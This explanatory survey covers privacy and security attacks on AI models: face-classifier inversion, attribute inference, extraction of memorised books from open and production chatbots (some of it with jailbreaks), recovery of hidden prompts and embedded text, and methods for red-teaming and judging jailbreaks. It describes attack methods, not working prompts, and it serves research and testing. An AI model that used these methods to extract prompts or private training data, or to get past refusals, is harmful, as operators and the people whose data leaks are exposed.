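The reason a face appears is easiest to see in softmax regression, the simplest classifier they attacked. It computes a score for each person by multiplying each pixel by a learned weight and adding up the results. A person's weights tend to be positive where her training photographs are brighter than other people's and negative where they are darker. An image that maximizes her score therefore contains the pattern of light and dark that distinguishes her. In a network with more layers, many different patterns can raise the same score, and many of them don't look like anyone.

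Fredrikson and colleagues tested whether people could recognise someone from a reconstructed image. They trained three kinds of classifier on photographs of 40 people, using seven pictures of each person for training and holding back three. They reconstructed one image per person from each classifier. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw a reconstruction with five real photographs and had to pick the matching person or answer that none matched. The right person was among the five in 80% of the trials.

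For softmax regression, the workers were right 75% of the time overall, although the paper's introduction gives a figure above 80%. When the target was present, they identified the right person up to 87% of the time. Random guessing would have been right just under 20% of the time. The other two classifiers, which had hidden layers, produced blurrier images, and the workers did worse with them, but still at least twice as well as guessing.

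The paper also reports that "skilled" workers were right close to 95% of the time. That figure deserves less weight, because workers had to be right in at least 75% of their tasks to count as skilled, which excluded those who found the images hard to recognise. The overall result is still good evidence that the attack worked on a very simple model, but much weaker evidence about the deep networks that later became standard for face recognition.

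### What generative models added

Searching pixel by pixel works badly on deep networks. The search can get stuck at an image that no small change improves, or reach a high score with an image that looks like noise. *The Secret Revealer* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2019) dealt with both problems by restricting the search to images that look like faces.

Zhang and colleagues used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a pair of models trained against each other. The generator $G$ turns a short list of random numbers, $z$, into an image, and the discriminator $D$ scores how real an image looks. An attacker can train both on public photographs of strangers, because the aim at this stage is only to learn what faces look like in general. Zhang and colleagues also trained the generator so that different values of $z$ gave images that the target classifier could tell apart. If the classifier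 scored them all the same, its scores could not guide the search.

The attacker then searches over $z$ and leaves the individual pixels to the generator:

$$\hat{z} = \arg\min_{z} \; \Big[ -D(G(z)) - \lambda \log C_y(G(z)) \Big]$$

$C_y$ is the target classifier's score for person $y$. The formula is the earlier one with its signs reversed and the discriminator's output in place of the prior. Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 100, ran 1,500 rounds from each of five random starting points and kept the result that the classifier scored highest for the target.

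The test used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities. The public photographs used to train the GAN included nobody from the classifier's training data, so information about a particular person's face had to come from the classifier. Against one of the best face-recognition networks at the time, the attack improved identification accuracy by about 75% over the earlier method.

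However, the generator fills in skin, hair and background with plausible detail of its own, and viewers may take a sharp picture to be accurate throughout. In the bank's case, the shape of the employee's jaw might come from the classifier and her hairstyle from a stranger's photograph. A higher-quality image is therefore not always more accurate, which also makes the usual measures of success less reliable.

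In *Variational Model Inversion Attacks*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022) had the attack learn a distribution of inputs for each label rather than search for a single best image, because a class contains many different pictures. They trained it for variety as well as accuracy, and report substantial improvements in accuracy, realism and diversity on faces and chest X-rays.

Zhang and colleagues also proved a result about which models are vulnerable. They split an input into a sensitive part $x_s$ and the rest, $x_{ns}$, and measured how much the sensitive part helps the model predict the label:

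$$U_f(x_{ns}, y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_f(y \mid x_s, x_{ns}) - \log p_f(y \mid x_{ns})\big]$$

If this quantity is at least as large for one model as for another for every label, an attacker's best estimate of the sensitive part is at least as close to the truth with the first model. The proof assumes that the attacker already has a fairly good idea of what sensitive features look like in general, which a GAN can provide. A classifier that recognises the bank's staff well must have learned a strong connection between each face and its label, and an attacker uses that connection to work back from the label to the face. A developer therefore can't remove the vulnerability just by training a more accurate model.

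### Attacks with only scores or labels

Most of the attacks described so far need the classifier's weights, but an attacker who receives scores can estimate a gradient without them. The attacker changes one pixel slightly, checks how the score changes, and repeats this for every pixel. When Fredrikson and colleagues tried this on softmax regression, it took about a minute and produced images that looked identical to those from the white-box attack, which uses the weights. For the more complex models, a single reconstruction would have taken 50 to 80 days, because each gradient required about two queries per pixel, or some 20,000 in all.

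Later attackers reduced the work by searching over the short list of numbers that a generator turns into an image, or by training a substitute for the target. To make a substitute, the attacker sends the target a collection of images, records its outputs and trains another model to match them. The attacker has the substitute's weights, so they can run as many white-box attacks on it as they like without querying the target again.

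Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Head to Tail*, combined a substitute model with a search method that needs no gradients. They report better results than the best earlier black-box attacks, with about 5% as many queries. *PPO-MI* (2025) treats the search as a series of decisions and uses reinforcement learning to make them, also aiming to use fewer queries.

Many owners return only a label and hide the scores, partly to prevent inversion, but a label still reveals some information about confidence. If an attacker makes many slightly altered copies of an image and nearly all of them get the same label, the image is probably far from the boundary where the classifier's answer changes. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2022) used this connection in *Label-only Model Inversion Attack*. They estimated the typical distance to the boundary from the classifier's error rate, turned the distance into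 artificial confidence scores, and trained an attack model on those scores.

*Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (2022) reports results comparable to those of the best white-box attacks and far better than those of an attack that uses scores. The comparison suggests that the earlier attacks made poor use of the information they had. Anyone with the scores can work out the label, so scores are at least as informative as labels, and the paper acknowledges that a score-based attack should in theory do at least as well.

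*Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (2023) also used substitutes, trained with the help of a generative model that learns from the target's labels. It reports beating the previous best label-only attack by more than 15% on every benchmark it used. *Unstoppable Attack* (2023) removes the need for a separate search for each victim. The attacker labels public images by sending them to the target, then uses them to train a diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise. The attacker can then produce an image for any label by entering only that label and some random noise.

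Some recent attacks target face recognition systems that have no fixed list of people. These systems turn each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compare embeddings to decide whether two faces belong to the same person. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) describes an attacker who can submit a picture and learn only how similar it is to a chosen user. The attack repeatedly adjusts the picture to raise that similarity. It limits the search by building faces from a small set of standard components, called eigenfaces.

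*DiffMI* (2025) uses a diffusion model that the attacker doesn't have to train for each target. Its test targets include two well-known recognition models, FaceNet and ArcFace, and two systems designed to resist inversion. Most of the faces come from LFW, a public collection that the paper lists separately from the recognition models' training data. These attacks extend model inversion beyond recovering training data, because they expose people whose faces a system has on file or has processed, whether or not the model was trained on their photographs.

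### A record, a class or a population

"Reconstructing training data" can mean recovering anything from one exact photograph to a general fact about a population. The harm depends on what the attacker recovers.

Recovering a record means getting back one particular item, such as the picture the bank took of an employee on her first day, including the scarf she wore. The attacks on classifiers described here have rarely been shown to do this. In the 2015 study, Mechanical Turk workers compared each reconstruction with photographs of the target that were not in the training data. Their answers therefore show that the reconstructions looked like the right person, but not that they matched any of the seven training pictures.

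Inverting a classifier usually produces an image typical of a class, because the score measures how well an image fits the label, and an image can fit very well without copying any single example. *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (2025) says explicitly that attacks using only labels aim to recover a representative input, not the exact one. An attacker who has the full list of scores for a particular image can try to reconstruct that image by training an inversion model, which takes scores as input and produces an image.

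How much a typical example reveals about a person depends on who is in the class. In the bank's classifier, each class is one person, so even an average of her photographs is a picture of her. In a classifier for chest X-rays, a class is a disease shared by many patients, and a typical X-ray of pneumonia may identify none of them. But *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* mentions that a typical image for a disease could show a rare condition. If only two or three patients in the training data had that condition, the image would reveal almost as much as a record.

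A population pattern is a relationship that holds for people in general, such as the one between VKORC1 genotype and the right dose of warfarin. Medical models are trained to learn such patterns, so nobody could object when they do.

### The population-inference objection

The warfarin attack uses such a pattern. If carriers of one genotype need less of the drug, a low dose is evidence of that genotype in any patient, including one who was not in the study. A pharmacologist could make the same inference from a textbook. On this view, the attack reveals a fact about human biology, and calling the result a leak of training data is misleading.

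Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, answered with a measure that leaves general patterns out. They run the same attack on people from the training data and on people from the wider population, and subtract:

$$\text{Adv} = \Pr[\text{correct} \mid \text{training member}] - \Pr[\text{correct} \mid \text{person from the population}]$$

The result is zero if an attack is equally accurate for people in the training data and people held back from it, because the attack has then learned nothing specific to the people who contributed data. In the 2014 warfarin study, the attack on VKORC1 was 3% more accurate for patients in the training data than for patients held back from it. The gap was small but persisted across different ways of dividing the patients. The objection seems right about most of the warfarin result, since the gap is small compared with the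 attack's improvement of up to 22 points over guessing.

The objection is much weaker against the attack on decision trees. When Fredrikson and colleagues trained trees on half of the survey responses, their predictions were far more precise for the people in that half than for the others. A tree that divides a few hundred people among many paths has only a few on each path, so its counts can come close to describing individuals.

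Yeom and colleagues connect the gap to overfitting, in which a model performs better on its training data than on new data. When they repeated the warfarin attack on several models, the gap grew with overfitting. Overfitting does not make every attribute recoverable, since they could not infer from a model of Netflix ratings whether somebody had rated a particular film. They also proved that an attack with such a gap can serve as a membership test. Someone who has a complete record hides one attribute, runs the attack, and guesses that the record was in the training data if the attack gets the attribute right.

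This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found that models that predict well are the vulnerable ones. They explain that the two results start from different assumptions. Yeom and colleagues assume the attacker already knows the statistics of the whole population, so only details peculiar to the training set are left to discover, whereas Zhang and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't know what goes with each label and wants to learn it from the model. The second assumption is more natural for the bank's classifier, because no public table of statistics describes what the person behind label 17 looks like. The population-inference objection therefore has little force there, at least when the attacker can't find her photograph online.

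Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, tested the objection with an attacker who had no model and used imputation, the standard statistical practice of filling in a missing value from similar records. They compared imputation with a black-box attack and with their own white-box attack, which looks for the neurons whose activity is most closely related to the sensitive attribute. In one experiment, each method had to pick the 100 people most likely to be Hispanic from a set of records in Texas. The table shows the share of correct picks by how many records from the same population the attacker already had.

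| Records the attacker already had | Imputation, no model | Black-box attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

With 5,000 records, the three methods differed by less than the margins of error, so access to the model gave no clear advantage. With 50 records, the white-box attack was about twice as precise as imputation. The model had learned the population's statistics from its training data, and an attacker who had no other way to get them could extract them from the model.

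Jayaraman and Evans found that most such attacks pose the same risk to people inside and outside the training data, so the attacks would score close to zero on Yeom and colleagues' measure. Jayaraman and Evans still consider it a privacy risk when a model lets someone infer a personal fact more accurately than they could without it. Yeom and colleagues had considered comparing attackers with and without the model, but rejected this because an accurate model would score badly just for learning a general trend.

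The two measures suit different decisions. For a patient deciding whether to contribute their records, the relevant measure is the gap between members and non-members. A hospital deciding whether to publish the model also has to consider everyone else whose genotype the model might help reveal, and those people can't protect themselves by staying out of the training data.

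## How text is recovered from language models and embeddings

A language model can directly output a passage it has memorised, because it is trained on text and returns text. An attacker who inverts a face classifier, by contrast, has to search for an image that fits the classifier's scores or labels.

Attackers also try to recover text that may never have been in the training data. One target is the hidden prompt, which contains the operator's instructions to a chatbot. Another is the text that was converted into embeddings, which search databases use to compare documents by meaning.

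### What a model memorises

A language model learns general patterns, such as grammar or how banks word an apology, from most of its training text, but it learns some passages almost word for word. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) distinguish memorisation from extraction in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. A model has memorised a passage if someone can reconstruct it by examining the model in any way. Extraction means getting the model to output the passage. Extracting a passage is therefore evidence that the model memorised it, but failing to extract it doesn't show that the text is absent from the weights.

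Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a study of attacks on image models, use a definition by Vitaly Feldman that compares training with and without one example:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr\big[f(x_i) = y_i \mid \text{trained with } i\big] - \Pr\big[f(x_i) = y_i \mid \text{trained without } i\big]$$

Here $x_i$ is the example and $y_i$ is its correct label. The same idea applies to text. A chatbot can finish the sentence "The capital of France is" no matter which single document its developers leave out of the training data, so it doesn't need to have memorised any one document to do this. It could reliably complete a customer's account number only if the conversation containing the number was in that data.

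A model tends to memorise more of the text that is repeated in its training data, because every copy of a passage pushes the weights towards the same sequence of words. Memorisation also tends to increase with model size, and Wen and colleagues note that it is particularly evident in high-capacity models. A memorised passage is easier to extract when the prompt quotes more of it, since fewer continuations then fit. These factors do not predict exactly which passages a model will memorise, and Cooper and colleagues say that the reasons are not fully understood.

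Famous novels are easy to recover because the web is full of copies and quotations. A customer's conversation with a bank probably appears only once in the training data, although developers often train a model on a small collection several times. High recovery rates for famous books therefore can't be assumed for private records.

### Extracting text from open models

Wang and Luan recount that Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attacker can reduce extraction to membership inference. The attacker has the model generate a lot of text, then works out which passages were probably in its training data.

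The usual test now starts from text that researchers know or suspect was in the training data. They take 100 tokens, give the model the first 50, and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50. Cooper and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no result hides something important, because software usually picks each token partly at random and the same prompt can lead to different answers. They calculated the probability of the exact continuation instead:

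$$p_z = \prod_{t=51}^{100} p_\theta\big(z_t \mid z_{1:t-1}\big)$$

In this formula, $z$ is the 100-token passage and $p_\theta$ is the probability of each token under the chosen way of picking tokens. A passage counted as extracted if $p_z$ was at least 0.1%, or one try in a thousand. To reach that threshold over 50 tokens, a model has to give the correct token a probability of about 87% on average, which almost never happens with text it hasn't memorised. For one quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, the 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 1 reached 35.2%, so an attacker would get the exact words about once every three tries.

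With access to the weights, this calculation takes one pass through the model per passage, with no need to generate thousands of answers. Cooper and colleagues moved their 100-token window through each book in steps of ten characters, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They did this for 200 books and 14 open models. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection that developers are known to have used to train several models.

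Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* almost entirely. It produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book when given only the first few words.

Cooper and colleagues note that a one-in-a-thousand probability of extracting a passage is good scientific evidence of memorisation, but may pose little practical risk if an attacker needs thousands of prompts to get the passage. They add that in later work they often recovered a nearly exact version of such passages in a single try, by choosing tokens in a fixed way instead of at random.

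### Extracting books from production models

Commercial chatbots are harder to test because outsiders usually can't see the token probabilities or control how the software picks tokens, and because a model trained for conversation tends to reply to a quotation instead of continuing it. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract 13 books from four such models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). Eleven of the books were still in copyright in the United States.

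The researchers first gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue the text exactly. If the answer contained an unbroken run of words covering at least 60% of the next piece of the book, they repeatedly asked for more without supplying any other text from it. They stopped when the model refused or wrote something like "THE END", or when they reached a fixed number of requests, though server errors ended some attempts early.

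The developers have not said exactly what they trained these models on, so Ahmed and colleagues needed a test strict enough for a match to show both that the book was in the training data and that the model had memorised it. They lined up the generated text with the book, joined matching stretches separated by only a few words, and discarded any stretch with fewer than 100 matching words. They then divided the number of remaining matching words by the length of the book. The measure probably misses some real extraction, because passages in the wrong order often didn't count.

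These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest matching stretch, in words | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | 31 | $1.37 |

As a control, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, long after the models' training data ended. None of the four models got past the first step, so their matches with other books are unlikely to have been plausible guesses that happened to be right. When GPT-4.1 continued *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote scenes with the right characters and a similar plot, which the test correctly did not count as extraction.

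Each row of the table comes from a single run with settings chosen for that model, so the table doesn't rank the models by risk. Extraction also worked unusually well on *Harry Potter*, and most of the experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book. Even the 4% recovered from GPT-4.1, though, amounts to about 3,200 words. All four models now have successors, and this experiment did not measure how much those have memorised.

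### Where extraction needs a jailbreak

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the books when asked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did not until Ahmed and colleagues used an existing automated jailbreak. GPT-4.1 usually needed far more attempts, often 10 to 1,000 times as many, and later refused to continue. In the *Harry Potter* run, it stopped at the end of the first chapter.

Earlier, in 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted training data from ChatGPT. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the attack used a simple, repetitive jailbreak unrelated to the text that came out. Nasr's team counted a passage only if at least 50 tokens matched a large collection of text that developers had probably used for training. The longest exact match was slightly over 4,000 characters.

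Refusal training makes a model less likely to recite a passage, but the passage can remain in the weights. GPT-4.1 refused to continue a book after chapter one, but when Ahmed and colleagues started it from the openings of later chapters, they recovered memorised text that they had not reached from the beginning. The refusal therefore did not measure how much the model had memorised.

A jailbreak can be the first step in a leak of training data. Suppose the bank trained its chatbot to decline any request to repeat old conversations. A customer who got past that refusal would break the usage policy and might also expose another customer's words. But most jailbreaks don't recover any training data, and some models recite memorised text without being jailbroken.

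### Recovering a hidden prompt

The bank's developers probably also put a fixed set of instructions before every customer's message. The customer can't see these instructions, but every answer depends on them. An attacker trying to recover them may have only the chatbot's answers or, with some interfaces, the probabilities of possible next tokens.

The probabilities contain a great deal of information. A language model computes them from its final activations $h$, which depend on all the text so far. The model multiplies $h$ by a fixed list of weights for each token, which gives every token a score, and then turns the scores into probabilities. For any token $i$ and a reference token $0$, the step that makes the probabilities add up to one cancels out:

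$$\log \frac{p_i}{p_0} = (w_i - w_0) \cdot h$$

Each ratio of probabilities is therefore a simple measurement of $h$. A vocabulary may have more than 100,000 tokens, but $h$ usually has only a few thousand numbers, so a few thousand well-chosen ratios contain the same information as the full list of probabilities.

*Model Inversion Attacks*, a survey by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024, since updated), describes several attacks that use such signals. Morris and colleagues trained a separate model to turn one list of next-token probabilities back into the text before it. Nazir and colleagues extended this to a series of lists, compressed with the ratios above. Another method, output2prompt, needs no probabilities. The attacker collects several answers that a chatbot gave under the same hidden prompt, and a trained model uses them to reconstruct the prompt, reportedly with a close match. Training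 these models requires many examples of prompts paired with outputs, which a limit on queries can make hard to collect.

A reconstruction can be useful without being exact. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) mentions an attack called PRSA, in which the attacker infers a prompt's purpose from a few inputs and outputs, then writes a new prompt that does the same job. Similarity to the original wording is therefore the wrong test of whether PRSA succeeded.

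Some attacks on prompts exploit the software around the model. To save time, a service can keep a key-value cache of intermediate results for text it has already processed, and reuse them when another request begins with the same text. In an attack called PromptPeek, an ordinary user sends guesses at somebody else's prompt. Changes in the order in which the service handles requests reveal whether a guess matched the start of that prompt. Other researchers have used response times to detect the same kind of reuse between users. Engineers could stop this leak by keeping each user's cache separate, without changing the model's weights.

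### Recovering text from embeddings

Suppose the bank also converts customers' letters into embeddings so that staff can search for letters with a similar meaning. Someone who copies the database gets only rows of numbers, but may be able to reconstruct the customers' letters from them by using the same embedding model, so the loss could be more serious than the bank assumes.

Early attacks recovered only some of a text's content from its embedding. According to Zhou and colleagues, Song and Raghunathan trained a model in 2020 to predict which words a text contained, but not their order. A later method, GEIA, used a language model to write a whole sentence from the embedding.

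In 2023, Morris and colleagues introduced Vec2Text, which recovers text from an embedding by improving a guess over several rounds. A trained model writes the first guess from the stolen embedding. The attacker then runs the guess through the embedding model, and a correction model uses the difference between the new embedding and the stolen one to write a better guess. The attacker doesn't need access to the embedding model's weights, but must query the model in every round for each text.

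Chen and colleagues extended the method to other languages in 2024 and found multilingual embedding models more susceptible than monolingual ones. Huang and colleagues removed the need to query the victim's embedding model. Their attacker instead needs a small leaked sample of texts and their embeddings to train a substitute model, then learns to invert the substitute.

A fluent reconstruction can still be wrong. Embeddings preserve meaning better than exact wording, so a recovered letter might describe the right complaint in different words. The language model that writes the text can also add plausible details that were not in the original. A paraphrase may be enough for an attacker who wants to know whether a customer is in debt, but not for one who needs an account number.

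### What "injective and hence invertible" means

The strongest claim about recovering text comes from Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. A function is injective if two different inputs never give the same output. They proved this for the step from a prompt $s$ to the activations $r$ at its last token, in the standard kind of language model that writes from left to right:

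$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s;\theta) \neq r(s';\theta)$$

The proof begins with two fixed prompts and treats the distance between their activations as a function of the weights $\theta$. Every part of the network is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so the distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, like a thin curve on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues ruled out the first case by constructing weights for which the distance is not zero. Weights drawn at random from a continuous range therefore have zero probability of falling in that set, and the proof shows that ordinary training doesn't move them there. The result covers every pair of prompts because a model accepts only finitely many prompts up to a given length.

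They also looked for exceptions by comparing the activations for 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two that were the same. In another test, they added every possible next token to ten prompts with very similar activations, which produced more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found no matches.

Nikolaou and colleagues developed an algorithm, SIPIT, that finds the only prompt that fits a given set of activations. The attacker needs the model's weights and the activations at every position in the prompt. Because the activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point, the attacker can try candidates for the first token until one gives the right activations, then do the same for each later token. SIPIT uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On GPT-2 Small, it exactly recovered all 100 of the 20-token prompts tested, in an average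 of 28 seconds each. Trying candidates in random order took more than an hour. On a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, recovering ten tokens took about nine minutes.

Słowikowski and Majewski tested a slower method on GPT-2 in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026). It recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly in its standard setting and 97.5% with a longer search and more candidates, at about 27 seconds per token. SIPIT recovered all the prompts in their comparison and was at least 27 times as fast. But the slower method also lets an attacker check a result without knowing the original text, because after a wrong token the computed activations stop matching the leaked ones, and the error grows over the rest of the prompt.

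The proof assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) points out that low-precision training and some common training techniques also fall outside the proof's assumptions. In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found no coinciding activations at full precision or when they were rounded to 8 bits, but found a few at 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues found none in 4-bit models, but they had rounded the weights. Rounding the activations is more likely to make them coincide, since it directly changes the numbers that have to differ.

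The access requirement is a bigger limit in practice. A customer in the bank's chat window doesn't have the activations and usually doesn't have the weights of the exact model. An attacker would need something like a leaked cache or control of a server that handles part of the computation. In principle, the activations at the last token are enough to identify the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues left an efficient method for doing this to future work.

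The theorem also concerns a model's inputs, not its training data. It holds the weights fixed and compares the activations for different prompts, so it doesn't address whether different training sets lead to different weights or whether anyone could recover the training text from the weights. Nikolaou and colleagues make the same distinction when they discuss a 2024 opinion in which Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model's parameters are not personal data. Their result doesn't settle that question, but it does imply that a company storing the activations for a customer's message should protect them as carefully as the message itself.

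### Which of these attacks count as model inversion

Researchers disagree about what counts as model inversion. Zhou and colleagues include recovering prompts and recovering text from embeddings or activations, because in each case the attacker observes a signal and works back to the input that produced it. They exclude training-data extraction, which they call an adjacent problem, because the attacker samples memorised text from the model without inverting any signal. Wang and Luan also list model inversion and training-data extraction as separate attacks. For images, Wen and colleagues treat model inversion as one form of "data reconstruction".

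The classification by Zhou and colleagues fits the method well but fits their own definition less well. They define model inversion as recovering training data, or sensitive characteristics that the model represents, but a hidden prompt or a customer's letter may not have been in any training set. If model inversion has to recover training data, prompt recovery and embedding inversion are different attacks that use similar techniques. Training-data extraction has the same aim as model inversion but uses a different method.

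The distinction affects what the bank would have to do after a leak. If the chatbot had recited an old conversation, the bank would have to replace or retrain the model, but retraining it would not help customers if someone had stolen the embeddings of their letters.

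## How models are tested for jailbreaks

Testers measure how well a model's safeguards work by sending it jailbreaks and examining the answers. The bank could hire people to attack its chatbot for a week and count how often they succeed. The count would depend on what they asked for, which attacks they tried, how many attempts they made and who judged the answers. Two careful tests of the same model can therefore reach very different results, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026.

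### The policy and the requests

A test starts from a policy, because an answer counts as a jailbreak only if the safeguards were supposed to prevent it. The bank might prohibit messages that impersonate its staff, then write fifty different requests for such messages. It also has to decide whether to test the language model alone or the whole system. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports tests of both. Some leave out the safety classifiers to measure the model's own refusals, and others attack the complete system.

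The test requests have to be harmful even without a stated purpose. Suppose a tester asks the chatbot to write a text message from a bank's fraud department "so that I can trick people". Without the last six words, the tester is asking for a sample security notice, which a bank employee might need. If an attack works only by removing the stated purpose, it's unclear whether the chatbot's answer was a failure.

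Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem in *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's comparison of leading models. They used 360 requests, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half state a harmful aim openly, and the rest are technical questions with little or no legitimate use, whatever reason the person gives for asking.

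A jailbroken version of the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro drafted most of the requests, and two outside experts reviewed each of the technical ones. The experts mostly agreed about biology, nuclear material and cyberattacks, but agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where a dangerous procedure may also have an industrial use. As a control, Timm and colleagues sent every request to each model ten times without a jailbreak. Without this control, a tester could credit an attack with answers that the model would have given anyway. Almost none of the chemistry and explosives requests got a compliant answer from any model in the control runs.

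### Attacks and budget

A tester can fix every message in advance, which is called a static attack, or choose each new message based on the model's last answer, which is called an adaptive attack. Adaptive attacks are usually stronger, but they take more work because the tester has to repeat the search for effective messages for each target.

Timm and colleagues used only static attacks, which they built from 67 techniques. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request itself, for example as the missing chapter of an invented technical manual. Another 21 add something to it, such as a persona or fabricated earlier answers. A further 17 transform the content, for example by encoding it or turning it into an image, and the last 6 are follow-up messages. The techniques can be combined into more than 100 million valid attacks.

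From this enormous set, a program drew 1,000 attacks at random, spread evenly over the 23 techniques that carry the request. An experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks a system in order to test it, put together another 500. Trying all 1,500 attacks with all 360 requests on four models would have taken more than two million conversations, so Timm and colleagues tested them in stages:

1. They tried every attack on eight requests per domain, and kept it for that model and domain if it worked on at least four.
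2. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests from the domain, and again kept those that worked on at least half.
3. They ran the survivors on all 72 requests in the domain. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least three quarters of them, or 54.

The small first stage probably discarded few good attacks by chance. An attack that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four out of eight.

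*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) included adaptive attacks. The study, from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used HackAgent, an open-source tool in which one language model attacks another. It tested three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Its 7,826 requests ranged from insults and copyright infringement to malware and child abuse.

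HackAgent ran four kinds of attack. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), the attacking model writes several versions of a prompt, a scorer rates the target's answers, and the program develops the most promising versions further, here up to three levels deep. In Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), the attacking model rewrites a prompt after each refusal, for up to 12 rounds in each of eight parallel attempts. Persuasive Adversarial Prompts (PAP) rewords the request using a persuasion technique, without feedback. H4RM3L applies fixed disguises, such as encoding the request in Base64 or splitting it into pieces.

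A tester can also decide during a test how long to continue. The UK's AISI has released a tool called optstop that runs more trials where results are still uncertain and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough.

### Automated tools and human red teams

The bank could use garak, an open-source tool from NVIDIA, instead of writing its own testing software. The tool comes with a library of known attacks. Its probes send these attacks to a model, its detectors check the answers for signs of success, and it reports how often each probe worked. An engineer could run it every time the bank updates its chatbot. Although garak's developers call it a vulnerability scanner, it examines a model's answers, not the code around the model.

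PyRIT, from Microsoft, is a toolkit for building custom tests. The tester sets an objective, chooses converters that translate or disguise the prompts, and chooses scorers that rate the answers. PyRIT can also have one language model hold a long conversation with another and gradually escalate its requests. PyRIT suits a bank worried about one kind of misuse, such as impersonation of its fraud department.

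Both tools repeat and vary attacks much faster than a person could, but a person still has to choose the objectives, check that the judge works, and notice when an odd answer suggests an attack that isn't in the library.

Human experience made a large difference in FAR.AI's test. On SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 77% of the red-teamer's. The red-teamer reused a few techniques that tend to work, while the random attacks included many techniques that had no effect or reduced the success rate. Timm and colleagues found that both approaches succeeded most often in the same domains, so the red-teamer seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently.

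OpenAI had four private red-teaming organisations test GPT-5.6's safeguards over more than a month. Some of their testers had built up knowledge of OpenAI's systems over several launches. OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a powerful AI chip.

### Judging the answers

A large test produces far more answers than people can read, so another language model usually judges them. This judge can wrongly count a harmless answer as a jailbreak (a false positive) or miss a real jailbreak (a false negative).

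A compliant tone is a common cause of false positives. The bank's chatbot might reply "Of course, here is your message" and then write an obviously fake notice. An answer can also be too vague to use, or address a different question because the attack distorted the request.

A refusal at the start of a response can cause the opposite mistake. Franco read a sample of confirmed jailbreaks of Fable 5.1 and found that about a fifth opened with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing. One response first said it couldn't help with emotional abuse, then listed manipulation tactics as things "to recognise". A judge that read only the first lines would have marked it as safe.

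To reduce such errors, Timm and colleagues scored every answer in three ways. One automated judge rated how fully the answer complied, and another rated whether it addressed the original request. A third compared the answer with a list of harmful details that a useful answer might contain, compiled from the jailbroken DeepSeek model's answers. An answer counted as a success only if it scored at least 0.75 out of 1 on both compliance and relevance and contained at least half of the listed details.

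Members of FAR.AI's red team then labelled 600 answers by hand. The automated judges had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, including a third of those in biology. If the judges missed jailbreaks at the average rate for every attack, an attack scored at 75% would actually have worked on about 98% of the requests. The miss rate probably differs between attacks, but FAR.AI's counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

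The human labels contained errors too. The judges disagreed with the first human label on 84 answers, so reviewers labelled those answers again without seeing either verdict and reversed the first label in 18 cases. After this correction, none of the 200 labelled answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 was a real jailbreak. For those two models, the check therefore shows that false positives were rare, but not how many real jailbreaks the judges would miss.

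Franco used a panel of five language models from five companies to re-judge every answer that HackAgent's scorer had flagged. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of the five models agreed. The panel rejected 84.5% of the apparent PAIR successes against Opus 4.8, but only 6.2% of the apparent TAP successes against Fable 5.1. Relying on HackAgent's scorer alone would have greatly exaggerated some of the results.

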